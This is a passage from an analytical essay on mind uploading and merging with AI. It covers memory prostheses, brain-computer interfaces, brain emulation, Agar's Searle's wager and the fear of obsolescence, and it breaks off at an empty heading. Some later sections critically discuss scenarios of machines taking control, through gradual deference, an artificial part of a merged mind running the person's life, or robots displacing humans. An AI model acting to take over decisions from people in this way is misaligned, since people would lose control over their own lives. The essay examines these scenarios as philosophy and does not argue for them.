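Deep brain stimulators adjust a circuit's activity with much the same pulses whatever the patient is doing. A memory prosthesis is closer to what Kurzweil had in mind because it is meant to do some of a circuit's own work. That circuit is in the hippocampus, a structure on each side of the brain that is essential for forming new memories. Cells in a region of the hippocampus called CA3 send signals to cells in a region called CA1, which pass the results on.

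Robert Hampson, Theodore Berger, Dong Song and colleagues published the first human results in the *Journal of Neural Engineering* in 2018. Their volunteers were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. The experiment had four steps:

1. A patient saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others.
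2. The researchers recorded the firing of cells in CA3 and CA1 during the task.
3. From these recordings they built a mathematical model that predicted how that patient's CA1 cells would fire, given the activity in CA3, when the patient stored an image successfully.
4. As the patient looked at new images, the electrodes stimulated CA1 in the pattern the model predicted.

Stimulation improved performance on the short-term task by 37 per cent, and a later recognition test showed a gain of 35 per cent.

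The same laboratories then tried to help patients remember particular categories of image, such as animals or buildings. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) used a fixed pattern of stimulation for each category in 14 epilepsy patients. Memory changed significantly in about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category. It improved in nearly two-thirds of these cases and worsened in the rest.

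The implants in these trials didn't replace any hippocampal cells. They added a signal to living tissue that was already working on the same task. Berger's group has a stricter standard for a true prosthesis. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (2022), which tested the method on people with a history of head impact or brain injury, explains that ordinary stimulation may stop working once disease has destroyed enough of the network. A true prosthesis would then have to supply the hippocampus's output itself. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) still calls the approaches to memory "largely exploratory".

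The arrangement looks like an early version of Moravec's operating room, except that these patients remembered more, when Moravec's patient should notice no difference. Because the stimulation changed how the brain functioned, the trials do not test Chalmers's claim about parts that leave functioning unchanged. They also involve only a small part of one circuit, modelled for a single type of task. If such a device one day replaced a destroyed hippocampus, it would be the first real case of an artificial part doing the cognitive work of a lost part of the brain. The patient's experience of remembering would probably still depend on a living cortex.

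### Brain-computer interfaces in 2026

The best-known implants read from the brain instead of stimulating it. On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes how a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh, who previously used a stick held in his mouth, can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

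Neuralink had 21 participants by 28 January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, an enthusiasts' summary of the company's announcements. Its trials are open in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, and no regulator has approved the device for general use. Several participants have controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, about as fast as an able-bodied person using a mouse. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute with a system that links letters to imagined movements of ten fingers. These figures come from the company, which also says the device has caused no serious adverse events. In July 2026 Neuralink released a video of a participant steering a powered wheelchair, which 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese business report, treats as technically promising but still in need of fuller clinical evidence.

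Synchron's Stentrode, a brain implant, has only 16 electrodes, but surgeons can insert it through a blood vessel without opening the skull. Ten people had received it by 2025. Researchers have tested the older Utah array, a small grid of about 100 needle-shaped electrodes, in people since 2004. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, used four arrays with 256 electrodes in all to turn a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text, with about 97 per cent of the words correct.

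Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Even if each one recorded a different neuron, the implant would record only about one in every 84 million neurons in the brain. A person sending 10 bits per second continuously for a year would transmit about 40 megabytes, roughly a dozen phone photos. An implant like this can change a paralysed person's life, but it could not read out a mind.

When Arbaugh uses his implant, he decides where the cursor should go, and software translates the activity of his motor cortex into a command. He plays chess with the implant, but he has to think of the moves himself. Vance exaggerates what the implant does in writing that Arbaugh would have artificial intelligence "fused right into his brain".

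People who use these interfaces come to feel that the machine's movements are their own. *Consent in flux* (2026) discusses interviews that Johannes Kögel and colleagues held with nine users. One woman said that a robotic arm "became my arm" on about the second day of training, and she began to say that she had moved, not that the arm had. Users also tended to blame themselves for errors. When the system carried out a wrong command, one user got cross with himself for not concentrating.

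He may have been right about his concentration, but the software could also have misread a clear intention, and he could not feel the difference. Patient 07 made the opposite judgement when she disowned an urge that arose in her own brain under stimulation. People's sense of what they are doing is therefore flexible, and they can be mistaken about which part of a combined system produced an action. This matters for responsibility, especially if future implants suggest actions as well as carrying them out.

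*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025) goes beyond users' feelings and notes that, on many accounts, an implant that works closely with the brain literally becomes part of the person, as an organ is. That may be true, but an implant could become part of Arbaugh without being enough to keep him in existence, just as a person would not survive if only their kidney did.

### How far brain emulation has got

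Scan-and-copy uploading would need a very different technology. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that gives the same outputs as a brain because it has the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. The report calls a model that matches the outputs in some other way a simulation, whereas Searle would call both simulations. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation of her brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

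To build an emulation, researchers first record activity in a living brain. After death, they preserve the brain with chemicals and cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick. They image the slices, and software traces each neuron from one slice to the next while people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. Modellers then use the map and the recordings to build a working model. Current mapping methods destroy the brain, so they cannot provide the harmless scan that would leave two people claiming to be Kurzweil.

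In 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published in *Nature* a complete map of this kind, called a connectome, for the brain of an adult female fruit fly. It contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu, who also worked on the 2025 emulation report, led a team that turned the map into a computer model made of very simple artificial neurons. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a real fly extends its mouthparts to feed.

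This result is impressive because it came largely from the wiring and from knowledge of which neurons excite or inhibit others, but it covers only a few reflexes. A programmer could also attach such a model to a virtual body that already contained instructions for walking, and a film of the virtual fly walking would then make the model seem much closer to an emulated fly than it was. Zanichelli and colleagues want stricter tests that compare a model with the animal both during normal behavior and when researchers disturb particular neurons.

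Mammalian brains are far harder to map. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contained about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The team had also recorded the activity of around 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive, and it is rare to have data on both structure and function from the same animal. The human brain is more than a million times larger than this sample.

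The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the first connectome, that of a tiny worm, to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At that price, reconstructing a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a zebrafish larva's.

Money would not solve every problem in brain emulation. No one has recorded every electrical impulse from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Most connectomes lack the molecular details that determine how strong each connection is, and researchers can't yet infer what a circuit does from its structure alone. They also don't know which details an emulation needs. Large computers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with greatly simplified neurons. These simulations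 show that the hardware can handle that many simplified neurons, but they reveal little about whether an emulation would think.

An upload would also need the person's memories. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores them. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, though they disagreed about which physical features were essential. The median estimate was roughly a 40 per cent chance that someone could in principle extract any long-term memories from a static picture of a brain's structure, and about the same chance that a preserved brain's structure could be enough to build a working emulation.

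Kendziorra runs a cryonics company, so he has an interest in the answer, but the respondents were hardly enthusiastic. They expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. These dates are guesses, and emulation could come sooner if AI gets better at tracing neurons. The 40 per cent figure is more useful to someone considering brain preservation. It suggests that many specialists take the idea seriously, and that even the first requirement, a record of the person's memories, may not be met.

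Even a completely successful emulation would do little to settle the older arguments about consciousness and identity. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave out consciousness and whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality, and their proposed tests cover only neural activity and behaviour. A perfect emulation of a fly would help even less, because nobody knows whether a living fly feels anything.

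The fly used for the 2024 brain map died before the imaging began. Anyone can run a model of her brain on several computers at once, so the model does not help solve the problem of copies.

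## Whether it is rational to merge while the answer is unknown

Anyone offered a complete merger would have to decide without knowing what had happened to those who accepted before them. Every accurate upload would claim to have survived, whether or not it was conscious or the same person. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, expect a conscious upload to behave just like the original person, because it would have her memories and would probably believe it was her. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, thinks plenty of people will upload, since people do many irrational things, so there will be many uploads to question. But he gives their skill at convincing others no more weight than a subprime lender's assurance that a borrower will easily manage the repayments.

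Even being the first to upload would not settle whether the patient survives. If the upload is not conscious, nobody learns anything. If it is conscious, it knows that much, but it could be a new person with the patient's memories, who would have exactly the same evidence of having survived.

### Searle's wager

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar treated this uncertainty as a bet, which he called Searle's wager. He modelled it on Pascal's wager, the argument that people who doubt God's existence should still try to believe, because even a small chance of eternal paradise is worth more than believing costs. A candidate for uploading bets on whether Kurzweil or Searle is right about conscious computers. Agar's 2011 article sets out four outcomes:

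| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is conscious and is the same person | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Stay mostly biological | The person lives, with the enhancements a biological brain allows | The person lives, with the same enhancements, and has avoided death |
| Upload and destroy the brain | The person lives, free of disease and with a far greater intellect | The person is dead, and a machine without experience takes their place |

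Agar leaves out the possibility that the upload is conscious but is a different person. For a purely self-interested person, this is as bad as death, so it belongs in the right-hand column (though Parfit would say it is much less bad). So someone who thinks Searle is wrong about computers may still have a reason to refuse uploading.

According to Agar, even a person who is 80 per cent sure that Kurzweil is right should stay biological. His argument assumes that people facing the choice will already have very good lives to lose. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey predicts that medicine will reach "longevity escape velocity", when new treatments add years to people's lives faster than the years pass. People with access to them could expect to live for about a thousand years. Agar does not vouch for this prediction. He argues only that life extension will probably come before uploading, because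 uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain and a way to convert all its relevant workings into computation.

If Agar is right that biological enhancement will come before uploading, few candidates for uploading will be terminally ill, and those who died would lose centuries of life. They would also have less to gain, since they would already have good health and an easy command of foreign languages. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with terminal cancer and no other hope.

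In *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), the legal scholar John Danaher is puzzled that Agar relies on which technology will *probably* come first. A patient needs to know which treatments exist when they have to choose. If uploading is the only one, earlier forecasts of an alternative do not help them.

### Levy's reply and Agar's answer

Agar wrote that the wager requires only a nonzero probability that Searle is right. In *Searle's Wager*, published in the journal *AI & Society*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2011) replied that too many actions might cause death for anyone to avoid them all. Danaher gives some of Levy's examples in an earlier post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Crossing the road might kill someone. So might the brain implants that Agar himself seems to endorse, if the brain is less modular than he assumes and replacing one part ends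 consciousness altogether. Pascal could ignore the size of the probability because his reward was infinite, but uploading offers only finite gains.

Agar conceded the point in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), his answer to Levy in the same journal. He now said the risk of death had to be reasonably large, and argued that it was. As Danaher reports, he relied on a principle of epistemic modesty, the idea that people should take seriously the possibility that they are wrong when others who know as much and have no ulterior motive disagree with them. Agar imagined an omniscient being who offers a philosopher a bet on physicalism, the view that everything is physical. The philosopher wins a little money if physicalism is true and dies if it is false. Agar is pretty sure physicalism is true, but he would not take the bet.

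Danaher objects that this only restates the wager in a more general form. The bet is also easy to refuse because the prize is so small. A person who would not risk death for fifty pounds might risk it for an extra thousand years, so the example does not show how much risk is too much. People who are sure that uploading is fatal also have to be modest and allow some chance that it is not, and for a dying person a small chance may be enough.

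Levy and Agar also disagreed about what people would gain. Agar pointed out that most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average. The first million buys most of what they want. He thought modest enhancements would similarly satisfy most of people's desires, and uploading would add abilities that few people have a particular use for. Uploading might even take away desires they value, such as a parent's wish to look after a child.

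According to Danaher's account for the IEET, Levy replied that the value of a prize depends on where a person starts. A multimillionaire might care little about another million but a great deal about another 150 million. People who had already lived for centuries with enhanced minds might likewise find further biological improvements dull. Levy accused Agar of judging the gains as people today would and the losses as their long-lived descendants would.

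This complaint is fair. Agar had already replied that nobody can adopt the outlook of a superintelligent being before becoming one. But by his own account, the people making the choice will already have enhanced minds, so they may find the larger reward more attractive than people do now. His worry about losing one's desires is harder to dismiss, because it applies however enhanced a person already is.

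### When the choice changes

Some invented figures show how much each of these disagreements matters. Let *p* be the chance of surviving the merger, *M* the value of the merged life to the person deciding, and *B* the value to them of life without merging. Death counts as zero. Merging is then worth *p* × *M* on average, so it is the better bet when *p* is greater than *B* ÷ *M*.

The table measures value in years of good life, as the person sees them now. A merged life might last a million years and still be worth only 1,200 of those years to someone who cared little about most of what it added.

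| Who is deciding | Without merger (*B*) | With successful merger (*M*) | Merging is the better bet if the chance of survival is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with life extension who sees a small gain | 1,000 | 1,200 | 83 per cent |
| Someone with life extension who sees a doubling | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50 per cent |
| Someone with life extension who sees a tenfold gain | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 per cent |
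| A healthy forty-year-old without life extension | 40 | 1,200 | 3.3 per cent |
| Someone with a month to live | 1/12 | 1,200 | 0.007 per cent |
| Someone with a month to live, if merger adds only forty years | 1/12 | 40 | 0.2 per cent |

At Agar's figure of 80 per cent, only the person in the first row should refuse, because 80 per cent of 1,200 is 960, which is less than the value of the life that person already expects. His advice is right at that level of confidence only if the merged life is less than 25 per cent better than the life the person already expects. The forty-year-old in the fourth row would get the same merged life as the person in the first but could accept odds of one in thirty, a difference due entirely to life extension.

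However, Agar's 80 per cent was the chance that computers can think, and survival also requires that the upload be the same person. If someone puts the chance of that at 60 per cent, given that the upload is conscious, the chance of surviving falls to 48 per cent, and the person in the second row should refuse as well.

A large gain may also make survival less likely. Agar notes that unconscious brain processes, such as working out the path of a tennis ball, are much faster than conscious thought. He suggests that if a mind ran a million times faster, its thoughts might all be too brief to be conscious. Engineers could slow the upload, but then it would lose much of its advantage. A tenfold gain in the third row might therefore come with a chance of survival well below 10 per cent.

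People with life extension can also refuse to merge this year and accept in fifty years, whereas a destroyed brain cannot be restored. Waiting would let them avoid early engineering failures, but they might not learn much about consciousness because, as Agar himself observes, philosophers still take seriously the ancient Greeks' answers to questions about it.

The dying person cannot wait and loses almost nothing by trying to merge. With no alternative, *B* is zero and any chance of survival is worth taking, unless the merger could turn out worse than death. Turner and Schneider mention cyberpunk stories in which governments or companies hack people's thoughts and threaten to cut off their implants. If such a life were as likely as a successful merger, and as bad as a successful merger would be good, a dying person would have no reason to merge.

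A harmless scan avoids the risk of death, but it does not give the original person the merged life unless Parfit or Cerullo is right.

### Metaphysical humility

Susan Schneider recommends "metaphysical humility" in *Artificial You* (2019). Turner and Schneider explain that philosophers disagree too much about personal identity for anyone to know whether a radical enhancement would extend a person's life or end it. They suggest that AI components should supplement intact brain tissue, not replace it, and that doctors could use biological therapies to keep the brain alive longer. They also want a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, to make sellers disclose the dispute about identity the way drug companies disclose medical risks. Customers might see a counsellor first, as many patients do before genetic testing. Disclosure could stop a company from advertising survival as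 an established fact, though it would not give customers a value for *p*.

Humility is a reason to avoid extreme probabilities, and whether that counts against merging depends on the alternative. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with Horgan, Schneider says she would stick to slow, biological enhancements to be safe. But if she had a month to live because of a brain tumour, she might "make a leap of faith" and try some brain chips. She is convinced that uploading would only create a double, so preferring chips makes sense if she thinks they offer a better chance of survival. But if a scan were the only option left, refusing it because it would only create a double would require a certainty that is hard to reconcile with humility.

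### Whether small steps avoid the bet

Schneider's imaginary clinic sells a package called Merge, which moves all a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. A customer might think this is safer than a scan because each step is small and they can stop. *Weak transhumanism* (2023) likewise presents moderate enhancement as a non-radical path to radical enhancement.

Agar's definition of uploading includes the decisive stage of a gradual replacement, after which circuits do most of the person's thinking. Danaher nevertheless reads Agar's wager as applying only to copying. Agar advises people to stop well before the decisive stage. They could replace "peripheral" parts of the mind, such as those that process visual information, and keep the parts responsible for thoughts they consider essential to their conscious experience. But seeing is a conscious experience, and if Searle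 is right about chips, a patient who followed this advice could lose it.

Taking small steps does not make the total risk small. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that chips cannot support consciousness. Dividing the operation into a hundred steps does not reduce the risk to 0.2 per cent per step, because the steps do not fail independently. Every step that replaces conscious tissue does some damage if chips cannot support consciousness, and none does if they can. The patient can limit the damage by stopping early, but only if they have some reason to stop.

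Agar imagines that surgeons remove the parts of a patient's brain that do arithmetic, preserve them so that they can be put back, and install an implant that calculates in a similar way. He doubts that the patient would notice any difference when multiplying five by five, since the answer would arrive in awareness either way. Even if the patient worked it out slowly by adding fives, the implant might be calculating without any thought and sending "bulletins" to the conscious part of the mind.

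He compares the patient to someone with Alzheimer's disease. People with Alzheimer's tend to notice their decline when they fail at something they used to do easily, but a patient with perfect implants would have no such failures to warn them. Putting the old tissue back would not help much, because, as with Chalmers's switch between neurons and chips, the brain would have stored the same memories either way. Chalmers thinks such unnoticed losses are very unlikely, which may be a reason to choose a higher *p*, but it does not give the patient a way to check.

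Imperfect implants are different, because they change how the brain works and patients can complain. Take the person in the first row of the table, who has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. Suppose that three quarters of the remaining risk comes from faults that the patient would notice in time to stop and go on living as before. The average value of starting is then:

- 80 per cent of 1,200, which is 960;
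- plus 15 per cent of 1,000, which is 150;
- plus 5 per cent of nothing.

The total is 1,110 years, more than the 1,000 available without merger, so this patient should start. If the patient could not notice the faults, the total would still be 960 and the patient should refuse. Going slowly therefore protects people against bad engineering, but not against the kind of loss Searle described. It also helps only if the patient wants to stop, and Miriam's yearly edits weakened the feelings that would have made her refuse the next one.

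### What philosophers and the public think

The philosophy database PhilPapers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, and 1,785 of them completed the survey. One question was whether a person whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation survives or dies. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for the uploading question and three related ones, counting everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it:

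| Question | Answers | Other | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | Survival 27.46%, death 54.23% | 18.80% | 1,016 |
| Teletransporter (new matter) | Survival 35.24%, death 40.06% | 25.52% | 1,575 |
| Chinese room | Understands 17.85%, doesn't understand 67.12% | 15.13% | 1,031 |
| Would you choose immortality? | Yes 44.92%, no 41.33% | 13.75% | 1,113 |

Another 99 people skipped the uploading question or said they were not familiar enough with it. Most of those who answered it had volunteered to answer more questions than the survey required, so they may not be typical even of the philosophers who took part.

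Philosophers were more pessimistic about uploading than about teletransportation, which produces a new living body. This suggests that some of them object to the digital medium as well as to copying. Doubts about conscious machines probably do not explain all of this pessimism, because 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, but only 27 per cent thought a person would survive uploading.

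Agar suspected that a poll of philosophers of mind would show some hostility to Searle's argument. These respondents came from all areas of philosophy, and two thirds of them agreed with Searle about the Chinese room. They could still reject his view of consciousness, because the thought experiment is about understanding.

If a patient with no other evidence used the share of philosophers who expect survival, 27 per cent, as *p*, the merged life would have to be about 3.6 times as good as the alternative to be worth the risk. That share is not the actual probability of surviving, however. An endless life may also add little to *M* for the 41 per cent of respondents who would not choose immortality.

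Evidence about the general public is weaker. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) describes a study in which 1,007 people read about a researcher who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his nerve cells one by one and copy his brain's functions to a computer, and then his body collapses. People who believed in a soul or an afterlife, and who also felt strongly that their lives mattered, were the least likely to approve. But the study measured moral approval, and a person can approve of someone's right to take a risk without expecting them to survive it. The story also ended with the researcher waking up inside the computer, so the participants already knew the outcome.

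## Whether merger answers the fear of obsolescence

Agar's wager assumes that people who decline to merge will go on living well. The fear of obsolescence is that they won't, because superior machines will leave them without work, control or a place in the world. In that case, life without merger would lose much of its value, and a person might reasonably accept worse odds of surviving the operation. Kurzweil went further and thought that people need not fear losing to the machines if they are going to become machines themselves.

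### Three fears in Joy's essay

Joy was most troubled by a passage in Kurzweil's book about a hypothetical future in which computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people can. The passage describes two possibilities: people might let the machines make their own decisions, or they might keep control of them.

If the machines decide for themselves, the author expects people to hand over one decision after another because the machines' decisions work out better, until society becomes too complicated for anyone to run without them. This would happen without a coup by the machines or a deliberate surrender. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". If people keep control, a small elite will run the large machines and no longer need anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else, and a gentler one might persuade them to have fewer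 children. Well-meaning rulers might feed and entertain the population and treat anyone who became dissatisfied. The author thinks people in such a society might be happy, but they would have sunk to the level of domestic animals.

Readers learned only on the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the argument.

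Kaczynski's passage combines the fear of becoming useless with the fear of losing control, but a person can suffer either loss without the other. A retired judge with a good pension may do no work that anyone needs and still run her own life. A conscript is useful to the army but has very little say in what happens to him.

Joy found a third fear, displacement, in Moravec's book *Robot* (1999). Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, which had the continent largely to themselves until a land bridge rose at Panama. He said slightly more efficient mammals from the north then eliminated almost all of them within a few thousand years. He thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Even if the robots bore no one ill will, robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and drive up prices until people could no longer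 afford to live.

The fossil record is more complicated than this, since some of South America's large marsupial-like predators had probably died out before their northern rivals arrived. But Moravec's argument is about prices. An economist might object that even a worker who is worse than a machine at everything can find something to trade, because the machine does better by concentrating on what it does best. That guarantees people some income, but it doesn't guarantee enough to buy food once robots are bidding for the farmland. Much would depend on who owned the land. Moravec accepted that governments could tax the robots' industries and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long time, but he still expected the robots to replace people eventually.

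### What Kurzweil's answer does for each fear

Kurzweil agrees with much of this forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected machines to take over nearly all routine physical and mental work within a couple of decades. He thought people would still have creative work to do because merging would expand their minds.

Merger would give a person who fears being useless the same abilities as the machine. A translator who had lost her job to software could have that software in her head. But an employer who can run the software alone has no reason to pay her too, unless she improves its work. In chess, a person working with a computer could beat the best programs for some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but the programs improved until the person had little or nothing to add.

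Kurzweil has a better answer to the loss of control. Kaczynski thought people would have to accept the machines' decisions because they could no longer understand them, but people with enormously enlarged minds might understand those decisions. However, according to Joy, Moravec warned how dangerous a human could be after becoming an "unbounded superintelligent robot", and Kurzweil concedes that the Singularity will amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations. If a small group merged with machines first, everyone else would face an elite like the one Kaczynski described, but more intelligent.

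Merger prevents displacement only for those who merge, and it does so by making them more like the machines that would otherwise displace them. If South America's marsupials had escaped extinction by turning into northern mammals, one organ at a time, the individual animals might have survived, but South America would still have lost its marsupials.

Kurzweil would say that humanity loses nothing comparable, because "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". But his definition of humanity is broad enough to include Moravec's robots, so it offers little comfort to the people those robots would displace. Kurzweil himself does not seem wholly reassured, since just before repeating the definition he asks who can promise that superhuman robots will stay friendly to "mere biological humans". His answer can comfort people only if it is about particular people who acquire artificial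 parts and carry on living.

### Succession under another name

A critic can object that even this kind of merger only redescribes the outcome it was supposed to prevent:

1. In a merged being, either the artificial part does almost all the thinking and makes the decisions, or the biological part stays in charge.
2. If the artificial part makes the decisions, machines have succeeded people and merely kept their names.
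3. If the biological part stays in charge, it slows everything down, and machines without a biological part will outcompete the merged being.
4. So merger leads either to succession or to defeat.

The figures for this argument come from Kurzweil, who expects the machine intelligence in people's brains to at least double in power every year while biological intelligence stays the same. In the table, the two parts are assumed to start out equal.

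| Years after the start | Artificial part (biological part = 1) | Biological share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| 1 | 2 | 33 per cent |
| 5 | 32 | 3 per cent |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 per cent |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.0001 per cent |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 0.0000001 per cent |

Starting with a much weaker implant makes little difference, because one with a hundredth of the brain's capacity would catch up in less than seven years.

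Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 matches the last row. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. By then the world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computers, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of the human race. He expected a year's new machines to match the human race's capacity in the early 2030s. A billionfold increase from there takes thirty doublings, which he fits into about fifteen years by assuming that growth speeds up.

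Computing has grown more slowly than that so far. Kurzweil reported in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, which is a doubling about every 16 months. At that rate, the biological share would take 13 years instead of ten to fall to 0.1 per cent, a delay that doesn't undermine the critic's argument.

Keeping the biological part in charge also limits how fast a merged person can work. Suppose a merged engineer has a project that would take an unaided person 100 hours. Her artificial part does 90 hours of the work a thousand times faster, but she insists on using her biological brain for the judgements that make up the other ten. She finishes in a little over ten hours. A machine of the same speed that also makes those judgements finishes in six minutes. Even if her implant were a million times faster than a brain, she would save only about five more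 minutes.

Slowness matters only if someone lets the faster machine compete. A government could require a human decision at certain points, much as courts require a human judge, and the engineer would keep her job. But the same law could protect her colleagues who had never merged, in which case nobody would need to merge to avoid obsolescence.

### Whether a small part can still be the author

Kurzweil's best reply to the critic is that part of a mind can do very little of the thinking and still determine what the thinking is for. An architect's computers may perform trillions of calculations for every decision she makes, but she uses them to work out how to hold up the building she wanted.

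The brain may already work somewhat like this. Kurzweil associates large neurons called spindle cells with love, sadness and moral judgement. He estimates that the brain has about 80,000 of them, or roughly one in every million neurons. Nobody is sure what these cells do, and researchers have since found them in whales and elephants. But Kurzweil is right that counting neurons is a poor guide to what matters in a mind. A few people have grown up without a cerebellum, which normally contains most of the brain's neurons, while a small injury elsewhere can change what a person cares about.

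Although a biological share of 0.1 per cent does not prove that machines have taken over, it does make a takeover easy, because Kaczynski's argument about society also applies to a single merged person. A merged woman might at first ask her artificial part for advice about investments, then about her career and her marriage. It would usually be right, and she would usually regret overruling it. After twenty years she might hardly ever overrule it, although nothing had forced her to defer. By then, switching it off would be close to actual suicide, because it would hold most of her memories and skills.

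Whether she is still in charge of her life depends on what would happen if she changed her mind. Suppose she decided to give up her career and look after her father. She would still be in charge if the artificial part began working out how to do that well. If it reliably talked her out of the idea, she would be in charge only in name, like a child king whose ministers run the country.

A defender of merger could also accept that the artificial part takes over, but deny that this is a loss or something to fear, provided that it has good values. If it had learned to love her father as she did and went on caring for him, perhaps that is all anyone should want from a successor. Moravec, as quoted by Kurzweil, similarly expected his robots to learn people's skills and "share our goals and values".

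But then nobody needs to merge, because a machine that had never been part of a person could have good values too. The task would be to give machines those values, and Kurzweil admits that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI will embody human ethics. Connecting a machine to one person's brain might help it learn what she cares about, but it might equally learn her prejudices, and she might not be a good model for something a million times more powerful.

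### People who do not merge

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil calls people who keep most of their biological brains "mostly original substrate humans", or MOSHs. In his picture of 2099, people without neural implants cannot meaningfully take part in conversations with people who have them.

Kurzweil's 2005 book gives more attention to people who remain biological. He writes that the superior intelligences will appear to be these people's devoted servants, and that looking after humans will take only a trivial part of the machines' powers. In an invented conversation, a machine called George promises a woman called Molly that machines will revere their biological heritage. Molly answers that she had not hoped to become a revered pet. Kurzweil, appearing as himself, tells her that keeping her biological will take almost no resources, since all life on Earth accounts for less than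 a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. He compares this to people's efforts to preserve the rain forest, which Molly says are going badly.

The low cost partly answers Moravec, because machines that could use the rest of the solar system would have less reason to bid for farmland on Earth. But they would start out on Earth, where they would need the same land and electricity as everyone else. Molly's remark is also a good objection, because people could afford to save much more of the rain forest than they do. Those who refused to merge would have no useful work and little control, and they would depend on the machines' goodwill or on laws that the machines continued to obey. Kurzweil's answer offers them only a prediction that the machines will treat them kindly.

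Molly expects there to be "a lot of pressure to go over to the other side". Suppose a hundred people apply for ten jobs, and merging carries a 20 per cent risk of death. The first applicant to merge will almost certainly get a job if she survives, which may persuade the others to take the same risk. Once they have all merged, about eighty are left to compete for the ten jobs, and their chances are better than before only because the other twenty died.

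Merger would probably not be as wasteful as that, because people with better minds would also produce more, and some might cure diseases. A choice made under pressure can also be real, as when people accept dangerous work because they need the money. But if most people merged because they could not otherwise earn a living, their numbers would not be evidence that they preferred merged life to their previous one. Kurzweil himself thinks the pressure will be severe, and calls giving up technological progress "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations".

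### Competition after everyone has merged

Competition would not stop once everybody had merged. Nick Bostrom described where it might lead in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He was arguing against the comfortable assumption that evolution will go on producing beings worth caring about. One of his scenarios concerns uploads, who can copy themselves as easily as people copy software, so that natural selection works on them very quickly:

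1. Uploads start to divide their minds into modules that fit together in standard ways.
2. An upload that needs to do arithmetic, for example, can then hire a specialist module that does it better than its own.
3. Uploads that hire more of their abilities do better work at lower cost, and so can afford to run more copies.
4. In time, the most successful arrangements consist only of modules doing business with one another, and contain no complete, humanlike mind.
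5. If only something like a complete mind can be conscious, this economy has no conscious beings in it.

Such a society could be richer and cleverer than any before it, yet contain nobody who benefits from it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared it to a Disneyland without children.

The fifth step is uncertain because nobody knows whether consciousness requires a humanlike mind. Some functionalists might say that a large enough network of modules would have experiences of its own. In Bostrom's second scenario, which does not depend on this question, the workers might remain conscious but lose everything else that makes life enjoyable. Uploads that spent all their time working would outcompete those that spent much of it, as people do, on jokes, music, games and love affairs.

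In both scenarios, the parts of a mind compete as species do in Moravec's argument about the marsupials. An upload's sense of humour uses computing time, and unless it earns enough to cover that expense, cheaper minds will replace the upload. Merger offers no protection, since everyone in these scenarios has already merged. Bostrom thought the only reliable remedy would be a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order with the power to stop such competition, for example by taxing minds that do nothing but work. A world able to establish such an authority could also have protected people before any of them uploaded.

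### Slowing the machines instead

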